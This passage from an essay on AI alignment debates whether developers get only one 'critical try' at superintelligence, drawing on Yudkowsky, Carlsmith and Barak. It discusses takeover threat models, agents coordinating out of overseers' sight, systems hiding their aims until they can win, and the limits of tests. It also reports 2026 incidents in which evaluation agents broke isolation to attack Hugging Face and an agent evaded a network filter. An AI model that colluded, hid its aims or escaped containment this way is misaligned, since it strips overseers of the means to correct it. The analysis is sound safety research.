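The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners expected a German army to take at least three days to get through the forested Ardennes, long enough for France to move troops there. In 1940 Germany got through and France fell. The invasion was continuous, since the German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

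Yudkowsky uses the French case to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries. France could lose a soldier or a battle and carry on, but it had only one try at the war. Similarly, developers may get many tries at training a model but only one at surviving superintelligence. He says earlier experience still helps, though the outcome depends on whether people learn enough from it. Without experience of previous probes, for example, the Mars Observer might have failed sooner.

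All three examples are failures, and a list of first attempts that worked would give a different impression. Barak makes a similar complaint about the book, which describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that ran safely or the spacecraft that returned. Germany had only one try at invading France in 1940 and succeeded, so having one try doesn't determine the chance of success.

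Yudkowsky expects failure because he thinks that going from AI systems that cannot kill everyone to systems that can is a much bigger change than going from a test chamber to space, and that researchers understand the inside of an AI system far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. The claim about understanding is hard to dispute, but the claim about the size of the change is a judgment that nobody has found a way to measure.

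### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* describes a critical try as acting on an assumption that would lead to disaster if it were false. Even sipping from a bottle of water counts, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

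The concern about AI therefore combines several claims. Two are that a first critical try will happen and that nobody could learn from failing it. Both could be true while the risk stayed tiny, because the try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. The main reason to think failure is that likely is a further claim, that safer conditions cannot teach people enough about how AI systems will choose to act.

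Carlsmith adds that people may not recognize the first critical try when it comes, and that other critical tries may follow as developers build more powerful systems. If each of 50 such systems had an independent 1% chance of failing catastrophically, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 39%.

He also asks whether people could avoid having a critical try at all. The answer differs among his four forms of decisive strategic advantage:

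| Agents able to disempower everyone | What might prevent the situation | Carlsmith's view of the prospects |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, acting alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough compared with each agent | Achievable in principle, and worth working towards |
| Several agents that coordinate | Relying less on AI agents for defence, and stopping agents from coordinating | Harder |
| Several agents acting separately within a short period | Stopping coordination would not be enough | Harder still |
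| Several agents acting separately over a long period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next | Easier than for a short period |

The second row is harder because the AI agents that defend people against a powerful agent could join it instead. To do so, they would need a way to coordinate that people could not monitor, and Carlsmith regards research on preventing coordination as neglected. Defences that are not agents could also help, particularly if people can verify that they work as intended. Still, he thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of agents will probably become able to take over by coordinating.

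Yudkowsky and Soares object to plans in which several superintelligent systems police one another, because people would get only one try at making such a plan work. The objection is fair if a failed plan would leave people with no power to respond. It is weaker if power stays spread widely enough that people could lose control of some systems and still correct the rest.

### Barak's case for learning along the way

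Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, writes that if models were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could extend to human extinction. He also says that present alignment methods will not be good enough and that success is not the default. He disagrees about what people would see before such a disaster.

Barak rewrites the story of Bob with many Bobs. The early ones do coding tasks that last minutes, and later ones do tasks that last hours, days and months. They work first as interns, then as junior staff, then as managers of other Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town, another might govern a province, and eventually one might rule a country. The final Bob could surprise everyone only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks this is possible but very unlikely.

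In his view, people use what they learned from the first *n* problems to handle the next, slightly harder one, so they never have to leap from harmless problems to a fatal one. He expects failures to become visible and grow, perhaps exponentially, as abilities do. If it all ends badly, he thinks it will be because people had many chances and missed every one, possibly by explaining the failures away.

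Several further arguments support this picture:

- Different skills pass the human level at different times, so there is no single moment when AI becomes superhuman.
- People can use each generation of AI to improve their own defences and their research on control.
- AI systems can do many harmful things short of a takeover, and a system with bad aims would probably do some of them.
- Many copies will be running at several companies, so even if each copy calculates correctly whether to escape, people may catch some of them.

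How many chances people get to learn depends on how fast AI improves. Barak cites roughly fourfold annual growth in METR's time horizons. At that rate, a model whose failure is fatal would arrive three years after one whose failures are merely embarrassing, if its time horizon is 64 times as long. The gap would be two years if time horizons double every four months, and about 18 months if they double every 89 days. A commenter called Daniel accepted that progress would be fairly continuous but expected it to be too fast for the most useful failures to happen first.

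If progress is continuous, people also can't count on a safe interval in which AI systems solve the alignment problem for them. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak predicted that there would be no distinct "AGI moment", and no clear gap between the first AI able to do expert research on its own and the large-scale use of powerful agents.

In the book's story, a system called Sable develops its own goals while working on hard math problems. Barak doubts that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors, because such a run adds little to all the training before it. The experiments by Baherwani and colleagues give some reason for caution about this argument, since their small models gained whole skills in less than 1% of training. But the skills were simple, and the experiments did not test whether a model's aims can change as abruptly.

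Superintelligence might also require methods very different from today's, in which case lessons from current models would not carry over. Barak replies that superintelligence would then probably be further away. Another commenter answers that it might not be, because researchers could find a new method at any time, perhaps with the help of current models.

### Systems that can hide before they can win

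The strongest reply in the discussion applies even if progress is continuous and most of what Barak says about studying models is right. Let *X* be the level of ability at which a system with hidden aims can reliably avoid detection, and let *Y* be the level at which such systems could together take over. If *Y* is far above *X*, researchers can study hidden aims only in systems below *X*, but their methods have to work on systems all the way up to *Y*.

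The systems that researchers catch may also be unrepresentative, because a system that is bad at hiding its aims may differ in important ways from one that is good at it. Systems just below *X* would be more informative, but researchers would miss many of them. If a new training method made the signs of hidden aims disappear, researchers might not know whether it had removed the aims or only taught the system to hide them better.

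For this worst case, the rejoinder assumes that models with hidden aims are decently allied, so that one generation is content to let a later one win. A model that wanted power for itself would have no reason to wait for a successor to take it. The rejoinder's author calls the scenario relatively pessimistic but "not totally implausible", and suggests that researchers might deliberately create systems that are not allied, since those would be more willing to take risks or accept deals.

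How reassuring a clean record is depends on how often tests would expose a system with hidden aims. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all of a company's models have hidden aims, and ten generations in a row pass the tests. If the results are independent and honest models always pass, the chance becomes:

| Chance that the tests expose hidden aims in one generation | Chance of hidden aims after ten clean generations |
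|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

The top row matches Barak's expectation that many Bobs would give themselves away. The bottom row applies between *X* and *Y*, where further clean results add nothing. The results are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a company may have the same blind spot in its tests of every generation.

Another commenter considered a single system that waits until its chances are good. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when it believes the chance is at least 23%. People would see good behaviour for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acted on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. The company would learn that the system was willing to attempt a takeover, but at an 18% risk of losing control.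 If the system waited for 99%, the same trick would expose it only when its real chance was 94%.

Barak answered that this calculation treats the AI as one entity that cares only about escape and takeover. He said that he and his colleagues had already observed some tendency towards covert behaviour in existing models. He said little about the gap between *X* and *Y*. He agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but said that research on current models could still give useful insights. One of these might be that the problem is getting worse and has no good solution yet.

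### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious test of these arguments so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

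The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August.

Much of this supports Barak's side. The failure was large and public, and it happened while people could still stop the agents, investigate them and change how companies train and test models. It also led Anthropic to search its records, where it found break-ins by its own models. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, which shows that agents in the same test can act differently and makes it more plausible that some would expose a conspiracy.

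Yudkowsky's side can reply that the agents could not have taken control of anything that mattered to human survival. Judging by METR's account of their motives, they were also not waiting for a better opportunity. An attack by systems too weak to win is what both sides would expect Before, so it does little to settle which of them is right about After. The delay in tracing the attack counts somewhat against Barak, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect the agents with it, even though they had made no lasting attempt to escape blame.

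The incident is more informative about coordination. Carlsmith's second row depends on stopping AI agents from working together, but here hundreds of agents worked together in a test whose designers believed the agents were isolated. This example doesn't rely on assuming superhuman ability or long-term plans. It makes isolation look like a less dependable safeguard, though it does not show that agents could coordinate a takeover.

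In the discussion of Barak's review, Daniel had described the kind of failure that would reassure him. An AI system would scheme against the company that created it, take over its data centre or persuade its leaders to trust it, and then get caught, preferably several times before any system succeeded. The Hugging Face attack involved a real victim and unauthorized cooperation, but it was not an attempt to control OpenAI. Another commenter wanted developers to nearly eliminate failures on safety tasks within current models' abilities before building stronger models. Judging by the incidents of 2026, developers are well short of that standard.

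Barak's argument also depends on lessons carrying over from one generation of models to the next, and the record is mixed. In simulations, Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI was able to stop that run and pause other work with its most capable models, so the failure was still correctable, but two months of attention to containment had not prevented it.

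If such incidents become rare, people will find it hard to tell whether training and containment have improved or systems have learned to recognize when they are being watched. Researchers could tell only with a method that detects hidden aims in systems already good at hiding them. They could check such a method by training models to have particular hidden aims and asking investigators who don't know those aims to find them, but only on models that are still safe to test.
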